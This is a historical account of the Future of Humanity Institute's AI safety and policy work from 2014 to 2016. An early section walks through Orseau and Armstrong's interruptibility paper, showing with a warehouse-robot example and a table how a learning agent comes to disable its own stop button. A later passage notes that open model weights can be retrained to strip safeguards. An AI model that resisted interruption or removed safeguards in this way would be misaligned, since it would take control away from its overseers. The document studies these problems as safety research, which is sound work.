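### Working with DeepMind

DeepMind, which Google had bought in January 2014, was the company most openly trying to build general AI. By 2016, DeepMind and FHI researchers were meeting weekly to discuss technical safety and holding a monthly seminar that alternated between Oxford and London. At one seminar that year, Orseau, by then at DeepMind, presented his work on models of agents, and Evans led a discussion of a paper from Russell's group on how a machine might learn a person's goals by cooperating with them. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* describes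 a series of joint papers. The best known was *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016).

#### The problem of the button

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to prefer the actions that led to more reward. A person may sometimes have to stop the agent before it does damage. If stops reduce its reward, the agent may learn to avoid them, for example by disabling the stop button. If stops increased its reward, it might learn to provoke them. Armstrong had been working on a similar problem since his 2010 report on utility indifference.

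Orseau and Armstrong gave the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or, for a larger reward, carry boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person has to stop the robot and bring it inside. The owners still want it to go out on dry days, but it may learn from these interruptions to stay indoors.

For example, the robot might earn 0.6 for a day of sorting (the numbers here are invented). If it goes out to the yard instead, it earns 1 for carrying boxes and 0 for returning empty-handed. It rains on half the days, and on those days the operator makes the robot return empty-handed.

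Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a score, written Q, for each action in each situation. After every step they move the score of the last action towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward + the highest Q among the actions available next
- Sarsa: reward + the Q of the action the agent actually takes next

(The full formulas also discount later rewards, which does not affect the argument.)

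The best action available in the yard is carrying boxes, which scores 1. A Q-learning robot therefore values going out at 1, whatever the operator makes it do on wet days. A Sarsa robot averages the 1 from dry days with the 0 from wet days and gets 0.5, so it learns to stay in and sort.

Now the robot can disable the button before going out, which subtracts 0.1 from the plan's value. It can then carry boxes every day, so the plan has a value of 0.9.

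| Choice in the morning | Q-learning | Sarsa | Modified Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in and sort | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Go out | **1** | 0.5 | **1** |
| Disable the button, then go out | 0.9 | **0.9** | 0.9 |

The Sarsa robot learns to disable its button, but the Q-learning robot does not, because it scores its options as if nobody would ever interrupt it and so gains nothing from tampering. Orseau and Armstrong make a small change to Sarsa so that it computes its target using the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one the operator imposed.

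"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the institute, defines an agent as safely interruptible if interruptions do not prevent it from learning the behaviour that would be best if there were no more interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning meets this definition and that Sarsa meets it only after a modification. They also showed how to make an idealised agent, which no real computer could run, safely interruptible in a broad class of deterministic environments.

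#### What the result leaves out

The proofs describe long-run behaviour and require the agent to keep trying every action. If the operator brought the robot in every time, it would never learn that carrying boxes earns 1. The probability of an interruption can therefore rise towards certainty only slowly. This is tolerable for a robot that gets wet, but much less so for a machine whose first serious mistake could be irreversible.

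The operator must also interrupt the robot by replacing its choice of action, and the algorithm must record the replacement. If the operator instead lets the robot start carrying boxes and then cuts its power, the robot records that carrying earned 0. The average score for carrying falls to 0.5, and Q-learning then favours disabling the button, as Sarsa did.

A safely interruptible agent also has no reason to protect the button. If disabling it did not reduce the reward, the Q-learning robot would score both plans at 1 and might disable it by chance. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every kind of algorithm could be made safely interruptible. They were unsure about algorithms that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without scoring each action. Developers later used algorithms of this kind to train language models on human feedback.

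The paper was still a good reply to people who doubted that AI safety was a science. It turned one of Bostrom's worries into a definition and proved that some common algorithms met it and others did not. Any specialist could check the proofs. Orseau and Armstrong presented the paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, an established venue. More than a hundred press articles mentioned it, and Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg pinned it to the top of their Twitter pages.

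#### Other joint work

At the same conference, Jan Leike, whom FHI hired that year, won the best student paper award for work with Orseau and two others on how an agent should explore an unfamiliar environment. The result was in the general theory of learning, so the award is better evidence of the quality of FHI's recruits than of the field's opinion of safety. Leike soon moved to DeepMind and remained an FHI associate.

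FHI also worked with the research institute MIRI. Ten MIRI members came from California in May for a week-long workshop on the control problem, and the two institutes then ran a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley. More than fifty people from 25 institutions attended the series, with about fifteen at a typical session. By the end of 2016 a research community had formed, but it was very small.

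### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Some prominent researchers remained unconvinced. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* arguing that the experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He objected that Bostrom relied on surveys of opinion for his dates, and offered one of his own. AAAI had sent it to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had elected for sustained contributions to the field, and 80 replied. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results:

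| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | None |
| 10 to 25 years away | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years away | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. On that reading, 92.5% of the fellows saw no immediate cause for concern.

Russell and Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist and FHI research associate, replied in the same magazine in November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, so he could say from experience that the answer did not imply a lack of concern. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about danger, while Müller and Bostrom had in their earlier survey. More than half of the most-cited authors who answered that survey gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out badly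 or very badly for humanity.

They also found no conflict between the two sets of dates. The most-cited authors had given 2050 as the year by which there was an even chance of human-level machines, so most of them would naturally have put superintelligence more than 25 years after 2016. They stressed that Bostrom's case did not depend on an early date, since he had written that nobody could predict the date with any precision. They argued that ignoring a catastrophe because it is decades away would also mean ignoring climate change.

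Dafoe and Russell were right on the logic. A question about timing cannot show what people think about risk, and Etzioni's third answer grouped someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 with someone who expected it in 2500. Their own evidence was thin, though. "More than half" of 29 respondents may mean as few as 15 people, and Etzioni had the larger sample and the better response rate. His survey also found that a quarter of the fellows thought superintelligence would never come, which their evidence did not address. They responded with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an eminent expert can be wrong, but not how often.

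In his response, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about over fifty or a hundred years. He and Bostrom still disagreed about when to start work on the problem. If solving the control problem might take decades, as Bostrom believed, there was reason to begin now even if the danger was fifty years off. Waiting would make sense if researchers could not do useful work until they knew what the machines would look like.

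Later forecasts have cast doubt on Etzioni's 25-year horizon, which ends in 2041. Respondents to AI Impacts' latest survey saw an even chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042.

### What changed researchers' minds

Concern about AI among researchers did not begin with FHI and its allies. Dafoe and Russell listed Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among those who had pointed to the risks long before. The blog Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed living professors and senior industry scientists who had spoken strongly on the subject. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines. Many of the people who organised the Puerto Rico conference, or who met FHI every week in 2016, were already convinced that the risks deserved attention.

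Progress in machine learning gave others a reason to listen. In FLI's announcement of the letter, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, Galef (2015) wrote that rapid progress in AI had made safety research timely. Ough writes that FHI's staff turned to AI for much the same reason, as the field's long slump ended in the early 2010s. Then in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The book, the conference and the breakthroughs came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

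According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, technical researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey put the chance of existential catastrophe at around 7%. The 2016 survey that FHI associates ran with AI Impacts reached a much broader group, with 352 replies from 1,634 people who had published at major conferences, and the median answer for the worst outcome was 5%. The samples differ, and an average of a few dozen answers is not comparable with a median of several hundred, but nothing here suggests that two years of publicity had made researchers more afraid. The median was still 5% in 2023 and doubled only in the December 2024 answers, after the public had been using capable chatbots for two years.

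This evidence suggests that advances in AI changed researchers' views of its dangers more than books or conferences did. FHI and FLI more clearly influenced what some researchers worked on. In 2013, a professor who wanted to study the safety of learning systems had almost nowhere to apply for money and few papers to build on. By the end of 2016, there were 37 funded projects, and a leading company was publishing with FHI. Faster progress alone might have led to both the funding and the collaboration, since companies need systems they can stop, but probably later and with less attention to systems far more capable than those of the time.

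Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, made their fears about AI widely known in 2023. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* recounts the backlash that followed, in which critics asked whether people whose careers depended on AI risk could be trusted not to exaggerate it. FHI had already faced a similar problem. Musk's gift paid for much of the early research and drew public attention to that work, but Ough writes that opponents later used his enthusiasm against the institute.

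## The Strategic AI Research Centre and its first papers, 2015–2016

FHI and CSER used the largest of the FLI grants, $1.5 million, to set up the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC). Until then, FHI's researchers had fitted their work on AI strategy around other projects. Now they could hire people to do this work, and they had promised a funder particular results.

### What the applicants promised

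Bostrom and his colleagues described their plan in a summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The centre would "develop policies to be enacted by governments, industry leaders, and others" to reduce the long-term risks of AI. They saw danger in "bad actors" such as irresponsible governments as well as in the technology itself. They wanted to avoid repeating the history of nuclear fission, where policy had come after the technology and catastrophic risks had followed. They argued that safety strategies had to be developed before broadly superhuman AI became feasible, because putting them in place might take decades. The applicants promised to formulate, analyse and test regulatory approaches.

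The application went further than Bostrom's book of the year before, which put analysis and recruiting capable people ahead of specific demands. An official who read only the application would have expected draft rules.

Oxford announced the award on 1 July 2015. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the money, about £1 million, would make FHI the world's largest research institute working on the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people. This reflected the small size of the field more than the size of FHI, which had about 24 people at the end of 2016, including associates and support staff. A day after the announcement, the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) called the new body the Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence.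 This name left out the word "policy", and later names did too.

The centre's start can be dated to either 2015 or 2016. Kumar gives 2015, the year of the grant, and by that December CSER was describing the centre as a collaboration led by Bostrom and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. But FHI first advertised the centre's posts that month, with a deadline of 6 January, and the first researchers arrived and the first papers appeared in 2016.

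### The Leverhulme Centre

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave Cambridge £10 million for a centre on the future of AI, which made it much better funded than SAIRC. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), CSER and a Cambridge humanities centre had developed the proposal, but the new centre would be independent and would collaborate with SAIRC. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price directed it. Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley were partners, and FHI won part of the grant.

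The Leverhulme Trust's decision to fund the Leverhulme Centre is better evidence of academic acceptance than Musk's gift. Musk already feared AI, whereas the Trust had put out a general call for "bold, disruptive thinking" and could have chosen another subject. It also gave ten times as much as SAIRC received. However, the Centre was to study both the short-term and long-term effects of AI, so the grant did not show that reviewers shared FHI's concern with superintelligence. Bostrom welcomed the support for a "fledgling field" (Oxford Martin School, *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*, 2015).

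### Posts and people

Conn (2015), in *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!*, listed three posts at the new centre:

- AI: a technical researcher to work on the control problem. Candidates with a very strong background in machine learning could apply without any experience of AI safety if they were willing to switch.
- AI policy: someone from economics, political science or a similar field to identify risks and analyse policy options.
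- AI strategy: someone to judge which technologies that nobody had yet developed might affect AI, and what that would mean. FHI left the academic background unspecified.

FHI could not ask for training in AI strategy in these adverts because no university offered it. A fourth post belonged to a separate project, funded by Bostrom's European Research Council (ERC) grant, on how to make decisions about uncertain catastrophic threats.

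Miles Brundage, a doctoral candidate in the social study of science and technology at Arizona State University, took the policy post. He had spoken at FHI's 2012 conference. In a journal review of *Superintelligence*, Brundage (2015) had called the book a must-read and said it was clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. FHI announced that he would examine how useful formal models and simulations were for comparing AI policies, and organise a workshop where people from the field would test policies against possible futures. These two projects came closest to the testing promised in the application. By the end of 2016 he had a game-theoretic model of openness in AI and was turning it into a computer simulation.

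The technical post went to Jan Leike, who had written his doctoral thesis on the general theory of reinforcement learning. He began a project with OpenAI and DeepMind on what an agent should do when its reward signal becomes rare or disappears because nobody is supervising it. He also studied with Orseau how learning algorithms react when the reward changes. He left for DeepMind within the year. The Future of Humanity Institute's review of 2016 does not mention anyone who took the third post, on strategy.

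FHI staff and associates outside the new posts therefore did much of the centre's work. It is also hard to tell what the $1.5 million paid for. Kumar credits the centre with three publications: Bostrom's paper on openness, a draft by Toby Ord on the atomic bomb, and Armstrong's paper with Orseau on interruptible agents. But Armstrong held a fellowship from another donor, and a 2019 correction to Bostrom's paper credits the ERC. SAIRC seems to have been more a name for the part of FHI's AI work that FLI paid for than a separate body.

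### Workshops and the atomic bomb

The centre held two workshops in Oxford in 2016. At the first, held with MIRI in May, participants discussed technical control and geopolitics, including whether countries might build general AI together as they had built the International Space Station. The second, a four-day meeting with CSER, was about policies for responsible AI development, and participants worked on classifying risks, international governance and surveillance. Kumar describes group exercises in brainstorming and analysis but reports no agreed policy.

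Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* compared the Manhattan Project, the applicants' own example, with the development of AI. It covered secrecy, the mobilisation of money and people, competition between states, and scientists' role in controlling what they had made. The bomb is the obvious precedent for a technology that could give one country a decisive advantage, and much of its history is on record. But it is a single case, and a wartime government paid for it and directed it, whereas private companies were leading the development of AI in 2016. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had accepted the study but had not published it by the end of the year.

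Brundage spent part of 2016 preparing a joint Oxford–Cambridge workshop, planned for February 2017, on how bad actors might use AI. People from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed to come. The workshop led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a widely read 2018 report whose lead authors were Brundage and Shahar Avin of CSER. They warned of threats such as automated hacking and targeted propaganda, and suggested that researchers reconsider how openly they publish work that others could misuse.

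### Bostrom's paper on openness

People were already debating openness in AI when SAIRC began work. In December 2015 Musk, Altman and others had founded OpenAI and promised to share its research. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Krakovna observed in *Clopen AI* (2016) that people both inside and outside the AI safety community disagreed about this, and that many had good reason to fear that a small group would control general AI.

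Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that he knew of no academic work on the question. FHI issued the paper as its first technical report of 2016, and the journal *Global Policy* published it the next year. Those he thanked for comments included DeepMind's three founders, who had a commercial interest in the answer.

Bostrom usually used "openness" to mean releasing all relevant code as soon as practical and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. Openness comes in degrees. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already presented much of their research at conferences, and even the most open laboratory could be more open by putting live webcams and microphones in its offices. He therefore asked what a little more openness would change.

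#### Effects in the short and medium term

Bostrom expected openness to do some good in the short term by letting more people use existing techniques at little cost. He thought the effect would be small because so much was already public.

In the long run, a firm that cannot keep its ideas to itself may spend less on research. Bostrom listed several reasons why it might continue anyway. Research keeps its staff up to date and gives it a head start, because rivals need time to copy its ideas. The research may make something else it sells more valuable, as when a software company gives away a program and charges for support. Publishing also helps it recruit, since the best young researchers want to build a reputation. This last reason explains why companies with no interest in the public good were publishing their work.

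He therefore could not say whether a law or professional norm that pushed every developer towards openness would speed up or slow down progress. He thought a single laboratory that chose to share more, especially in basic research, would probably speed it up a little.

Bostrom thought that faster progress would be good on balance in the short and medium term. He noted that self-driving vehicles might save many of the 1.2 million people who died on the roads each year. He also listed autonomous weapons, surveillance and lost jobs as possible harms, but answered each with a possible benefit, such as automated weapons killing fewer bystanders or surveillance reducing crime. This is the weakest part of the paper, because he called the benefits "perhaps at least equally plausible" without estimating how large they or the harms would be.

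#### Why openness could tighten a race

For the long term, Bostrom considered the control problem and what he called the political problem, which is how to ensure that whoever controls advanced AI uses it for the common good.

Openness might bring superintelligence sooner, which would leave less time to solve the control problem. Safety research was already fairly open, so more openness would mostly speed up other AI research. An early arrival would also have benefits, which Bostrom had described in his book. He gave these considerations little weight because slightly more openness would change the date only modestly.

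He was more worried about competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences are in computing power and data, so more developers will be close to the lead. Suppose that a safe control system takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is ready. A developer with a year's lead can wait that long and still be first, but one with a week's lead would have to let a less careful rival go first. The same is true if safety reduces performance, for example if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more developers near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

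Openness might also reduce the desire to win, because developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. In the 2013 race model, sharing code lowers µ, the spread of skill between teams, which makes races more dangerous, while a credible promise to share the benefits lowers e, the enmity between teams, which makes races safer. Bostrom did not calculate the combined effect, but it can be calculated from the 2013 formulas. The table shows the chance of disaster for illustrative values when every team knows the others' capabilities.

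| Situation | Teams | µ | e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little openness | 2 | 2 | 1 | 42% |
| Shared code halves the spread of skill | 2 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Shared benefits also halve enmity | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 42% |
| Three more teams also catch up | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |

In the third row, the gain in goodwill exactly cancels the loss of the leader's advantage, but the extra competitors raise the danger again. The model is too simple to settle the question, but it does show that anyone who favours openness for the sake of cooperation must also explain what will happen to the number of competitors.

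#### Who would end up with power

Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that one group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. He was less sure which groups would gain. If computing power is the main obstacle to building advanced AI, shared algorithms favour those who can buy a lot of it, mostly governments and large companies. If the obstacle is a missing idea, openness helps small groups.

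He illustrated the second case with a simple model. Each researcher finds any given key idea at a constant rate r per year, and a team needs k ideas to build the AI. A team of n researchers succeeds within y years with probability

[1 − exp(−rny)]^k.

Suppose ry is 0.1, which gives a single researcher roughly a 10% chance of finding a particular idea in the time available. If the AI needs three ideas and nobody shares any, a team of ten has about a 25% chance of success and a lone researcher less than 0.1%, so the team is nearly 300 times as likely to succeed. If everyone shares their ideas and only the last one is missing, the team has a 63% chance and the lone researcher nearly 10%, so the team is less than seven times as likely to succeed.

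Bostrom also thought openness would make a singleton less likely. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a tyranny or a democratic world government. He feared that without one, the world might be unable to cope with a technology that favours attack over defence. For example, if an organism that could devastate the natural environment were cheap to engineer, the chance that nobody would release one would fall as more independent groups gained the ability.

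Some people hoped that many AIs would keep each other in check. Bostrom doubted this, and pointed out that competition among modern humans had done little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. Laboratories that build on the same open code might also produce AIs with the same flaw, which would then fail together.

He concluded that, for someone who wants above all to reduce existential risk, the political effects of closer competition were probably bad as well. In a note he added that this might differ for someone who cares mainly about people now alive. A closer race makes wide sharing more likely, and a future civilisation could be so rich that an individual would gain far more from a guaranteed small share than from a chance of a large one.

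#### What outsiders could add

The best argument for openness is that it could improve safety research by letting outsiders take part. Developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get regular, objective feedback on what it can do. Outsiders with access to the system could correct this bias. They may also care more than the developers do about safety, which benefits everyone. Bostrom noted that the argument could count against openness for an unusually altruistic laboratory, since openness would let in people who cared less. He added that most laboratories will think they are unusually altruistic, whether or not they are.

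He ended by assessing each kind of openness separately:

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, unless it reveals too much about the rest of the system |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust and favours projects with widely shared aims |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, because it helps society prepare but may intensify a race |
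| Data | Much like code, with the added problem of users' privacy |
| Algorithms and source code | Beneficial now, but dangerous when superintelligence is close |

The last row suggests that a laboratory should be open at first and close later, because the ideas it publishes early would probably have spread anyway by the time they matter. But Bostrom saw no way for a laboratory to keep the option of closing and still credibly promise to share advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons to want openness.

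### Openness after 2016

OpenAI's founding had prompted the debate, and its early openness did little to commit it to staying open, as Bostrom had warned. It held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for much of 2019 because it feared misuse. In 2023 it declined to say how it had built GPT-4, citing both safety and competition.

Later arguments have mostly been about a model's trained weights, which are missing from his list. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have released the weights of powerful models. A developer can do this while keeping its data and some of its methods secret, so outsiders get the finished system but not everything they would need to build the next one. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer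 cannot recall the copies. Bostrom's idea of closing at the right moment works for future research but not for a model whose weights are already public.

Academics who could never have afforded to train a large model have used open weights to study how such systems work and how their safeguards fail, which confirms his point about outsiders. His argument about technologies that favour attack has also held up, though critics now use it more often to oppose releasing weights than to support a singleton.

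His main worry is harder to assess, because the race became close even as the leading American companies grew more secretive. OpenAI unveiled its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it, and four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its method. That is evidence that secrecy does not give a developer a long lead. But both companies were building on years of open research, above all the design for language models that Google researchers published in 2017, so nobody can say how far apart they would have been if the field had become secretive earlier.

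### The policy desiderata paper

In December 2016 FHI released *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, a working paper by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn on how to judge policies for superintelligence. Dafoe was still at Yale, and Flynn had joined FHI that year as a research project manager. According to the forum post *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, they edited the paper significantly in 2018. It appeared in 2020 as a book chapter, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*.

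The authors did not argue that superintelligence would arrive this century. They assumed it might, and asked how that should change what people want from a government. Under four headings, they listed features that would make the transition unusual and derived desiderata, or desirable qualities, for any policy. This is the revised list in simplified form:

| Heading | Features of the transition | What policy should achieve |
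|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Vast technological opportunity; danger from AI itself; possible failures of global cooperation; rapid change | Timely progress; AI safety; the ability to stabilise the world if catastrophe is otherwise likely; little chaos or conflict |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk; wealth and power may shift abruptly; nobody knows who will win; enormous wealth | Some benefit for everyone; a small share of resources for widely acceptable aims; reasonable continuity |
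| Population | Digital minds may matter morally; people could copy them quickly | No mistreatment of sentient digital minds; coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | Unfamiliar and technical questions; fast events; old norms may stop working | Wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; rules that can adapt |

#### How the method works

The chapter's subtitle, "A Vector Field Approach", refers to a mathematical object that gives a direction at every point in a space. Here the points are political positions, and Bostrom and colleagues asked which way each should move if superintelligence were coming. A socialist and a libertarian disagree about how much a state should redistribute, but the prospect of superintelligence may give both reason to favour more redistribution than they do today.

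They argue that growing wealth could bring this about. Giving everyone on Earth $40,000 a year for 5% of world output would require a world economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. At the pace of the past century, when output per person doubled roughly every 35 years, that would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson argues that once machines match human workers, the economy could double every year or even every month. A basic income would then cost taxpayers a small share of their income, and people who oppose one today because of its cost might accept it.

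In such a world, the authors thought it mattered more that the powerful were at least slightly generous than how generous they were. If a state became so rich that 0.1% of its income could end poverty everywhere, giving 0.1% instead of nothing would make an enormous difference, while giving 10% instead of 1% might hardly matter. They called this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

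The paper also argued for sharing the benefits on grounds of fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be exposed to the risk of extinction like everyone else, so she should receive a share of the gains if all goes well. The paper took up the argument in Bostrom's book for agreeing early to share the proceeds, and compared such an agreement to insurance.

Other examples concern rules that might break down. If a state gave digital minds the vote, their owners or the minds themselves could win elections by making copies. The state would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or let political power go to whoever could pay for the most copies. Rules based on consent could also fail if an AI could persuade anyone to agree to almost anything. The paper suggested that a contract might then be valid only if the person had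 a qualified AI adviser.

#### Why the paper stops short of laws

Bostrom and colleagues left concrete proposals to further research. They reasoned that the best policy depends on the powers, resources and political constraints of whoever adopts it, so a plan for a company would not suit a government. They also wanted people of many political views to be able to use the list, and proposing specific laws would have put some of them off.

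The paper sets no weights for its twelve goals, so two ministers could accept them all and still choose opposite policies, one favouring fast progress and the other safety. Some goals also conflict directly. The paper acknowledges that stabilising the world in an emergency might require intensive global surveillance or a singleton, but it also lists automated surveillance among the things that could help a regime stay in power without popular support. It calls for stabilisation only if a catastrophe would otherwise happen, but a government would have to decide when that was the case, and one that wanted more power would have a reason to claim that it was.

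The paper falls short of what the grant application promised. Bostrom and his colleagues had said they would produce policies for governments to enact, but a year and a half later they had produced criteria for judging policies that others might write. In 2018, Jade Leung, a researcher in the group that had grown out of the centre, told Kumar that they did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term" and that much of their work was still about framing the questions.

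The delay follows from Bostrom's reasoning in 2014. It might also reflect academic habits, since philosophers and political scientists are recognised for analysis and seldom for draft legislation. The work's first detailed proposal was the windfall clause of 2020, whose authors included Flynn and Dafoe. An impact case study in REF 2021, the national assessment of research at British universities, lists the openness paper, the desiderata chapter and the windfall clause among its sources. The university therefore counted the first two as useful research, although neither contains a policy a government could have adopted.

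### FHI at the end of 2016

FHI grew by a third in 2016, to about 24 people including associates and support staff, and raised £1.4 million in new pledges. Ten years earlier its largest project had been about human enhancement. It now described its work under four headings: AI technical safety, AI strategy, biotechnology safety, and macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect the very long-term future.

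The rest of the institute continued to work on other subjects. Piers Millett, who had helped run the United Nations office for the treaty against biological weapons, became its first policy specialist on biotechnology. Other staff proposed that laboratories studying dangerous viruses should carry liability insurance, so that they would bear the cost of the risk they impose on the public. FHI had also recruited the philosophers William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves to set up a separate Oxford institute for effective altruism, the attempt to find the most useful ways of doing good.

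AI strategy was growing fastest. Flynn and Dafoe had started a Global Politics of AI Research Group, which already had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. So many volunteers were a sign that people wanted to enter the field before it had jobs for them. For 2017 FHI planned to make AI strategy "an even stronger focus", with more work on what would happen if advanced AI arrived unexpectedly soon. FHI was also recruiting a specialist in international relations from a leading American university. The description fits Dafoe, who later directed FHI's new Governance of AI Program (GovAI) with Bostrom.

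Kumar describes GovAI as the main research programme to have evolved from SAIRC. Its researchers sorted their questions into three groups: where the technology was heading, how governments and companies would compete over it, and what institutions could manage it. They also took on subjects the centre had hardly touched. In March 2018 the programme published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a study of China's national AI strategy, and Leung was working on how private companies and governments would deal with each other. For these questions, researchers had evidence such as official plans, company behaviour and the distribution of skilled researchers and computer chips. The study of superintelligence mostly lacked such evidence.

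GovAI, which left Oxford in 2021, still lists *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* among its research. FHI likewise credits the 2016 desiderata paper to the Governance of AI Program, which did not begin until 2017.

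## Advice to governments, 2014–2016

While the new centre was still working out how to judge policies, other FHI staff were already answering officials' questions. Between 2014 and 2016 they wrote a policy brief, contributed a chapter to a report by the British government's chief scientist, spoke at the United Nations and gave evidence to two parliaments. *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study Oxford submitted to an earlier round of the national research assessment (REF), credits the research on existential risk with "considerable impact on policy" and mentions Bostrom's invitations to advise government departments and large insurers. Universities write these case studies to win funding, so it is better evidence that the invitations were made than that they affected policy.

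### The Global Priorities Project

Much of the advice went through the Global Priorities Project, which FHI ran jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity. The project's staff studied how to divide resources between aims such as education, health, enterprise and the welfare of future generations. Two of them, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Niel Bowerman, also held posts at FHI during these years. The philosophy faculty valued journal papers, so it made sense to produce policy briefs with a charity.

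The same few people often gave advice under the names of several organisations. The project's first major brief included descriptions of four: the project itself, FHI, the Oxford Martin programme on future technology, and CSER in Cambridge. Four of its seven signatories gave FHI as an affiliation, and a fifth, Toby Ord, also worked there. An official who counted the organisations would have overestimated how many independent groups agreed.

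### The policy brief of September 2014

The signatories of the Future of Humanity Institute's brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) addressed it to national governments and international agencies in general, and did not say who, if anyone, had commissioned it. They discussed four technologies: synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing (making products, including weapons, without central factories) and artificial general intelligence. On AI, the subject of Bostrom's book that year, they warned that one country might gain a decisive advantage over all others, and that a system above human level might do something destructive while completing its task.

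To show that prevention was worth paying for, the seven calculated the cost of the risk:

- World output was about $70 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, all future output was worth more than $2,000 trillion in 2014.
- They put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by technology at 10% over the century, or 0.1% a year.
- They assumed that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the value of civilisation.

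Multiplying these gives an expected loss of at least $200 billion a year. The 10% was a guess by attendees at FHI's 2008 conference, collected in an informal survey, but the brief presented it as an "Oxford-based risk estimate". If the true risk were 1%, the expected loss would be $20 billion a year, which would still justify spending a good deal on prevention.

The seven called these risks "under-regulated" and gave economic reasons. Everyone benefits from preventing a catastrophe, so no single country or company has enough reason to pay for prevention. Regulation imposes its costs on a few firms, while its benefits are spread thinly and may be invisible, so most of the lobbying is against it. Future generations have the most to lose but cannot vote.

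The seven thought many of the risks were "still too unknown", and in some cases too distant, for anyone to be confident in policies against a specific outcome, so they wanted governments to learn more first. They proposed that governments pay scientists to report on dangers in their own fields, add these risks to national risk registers, and commission an independent review like the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. They also proposed a contact point where scientists could report safety concerns anonymously, and compulsory insurance against catastrophic accidents for institutes doing dangerous research.

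Their longer-term proposals were more specific, and much more so for biology than for AI:

| Kind of measure | Biotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties on companies | Firms that make DNA to order must screen the orders, check their customers and keep records | None |
| Oversight of research | A government body to supervise public funding of the riskiest work, with an experiment on avian flu as the example | None specific to AI |
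| Technical protection | Vaccines and drugs that work against many diseases; early-warning systems, especially at ports | Subsidies for safe virtual environments in which developers can build and test AI |

The difference probably comes from how well people understood each danger. A DNA company can compare an order with the sequences of known pathogens, but in 2014 nobody could say what the equivalent warning sign would be in an AI laboratory.

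### The chief scientist's report

The government did ask for the second document. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote his 2014 annual report on managing the risks of innovation, and the Government Office for Science collected chapters from outside experts as evidence for it. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) was the chapter on threats to human survival. Like the brief, it covered technological risk in general, with one section on AI.

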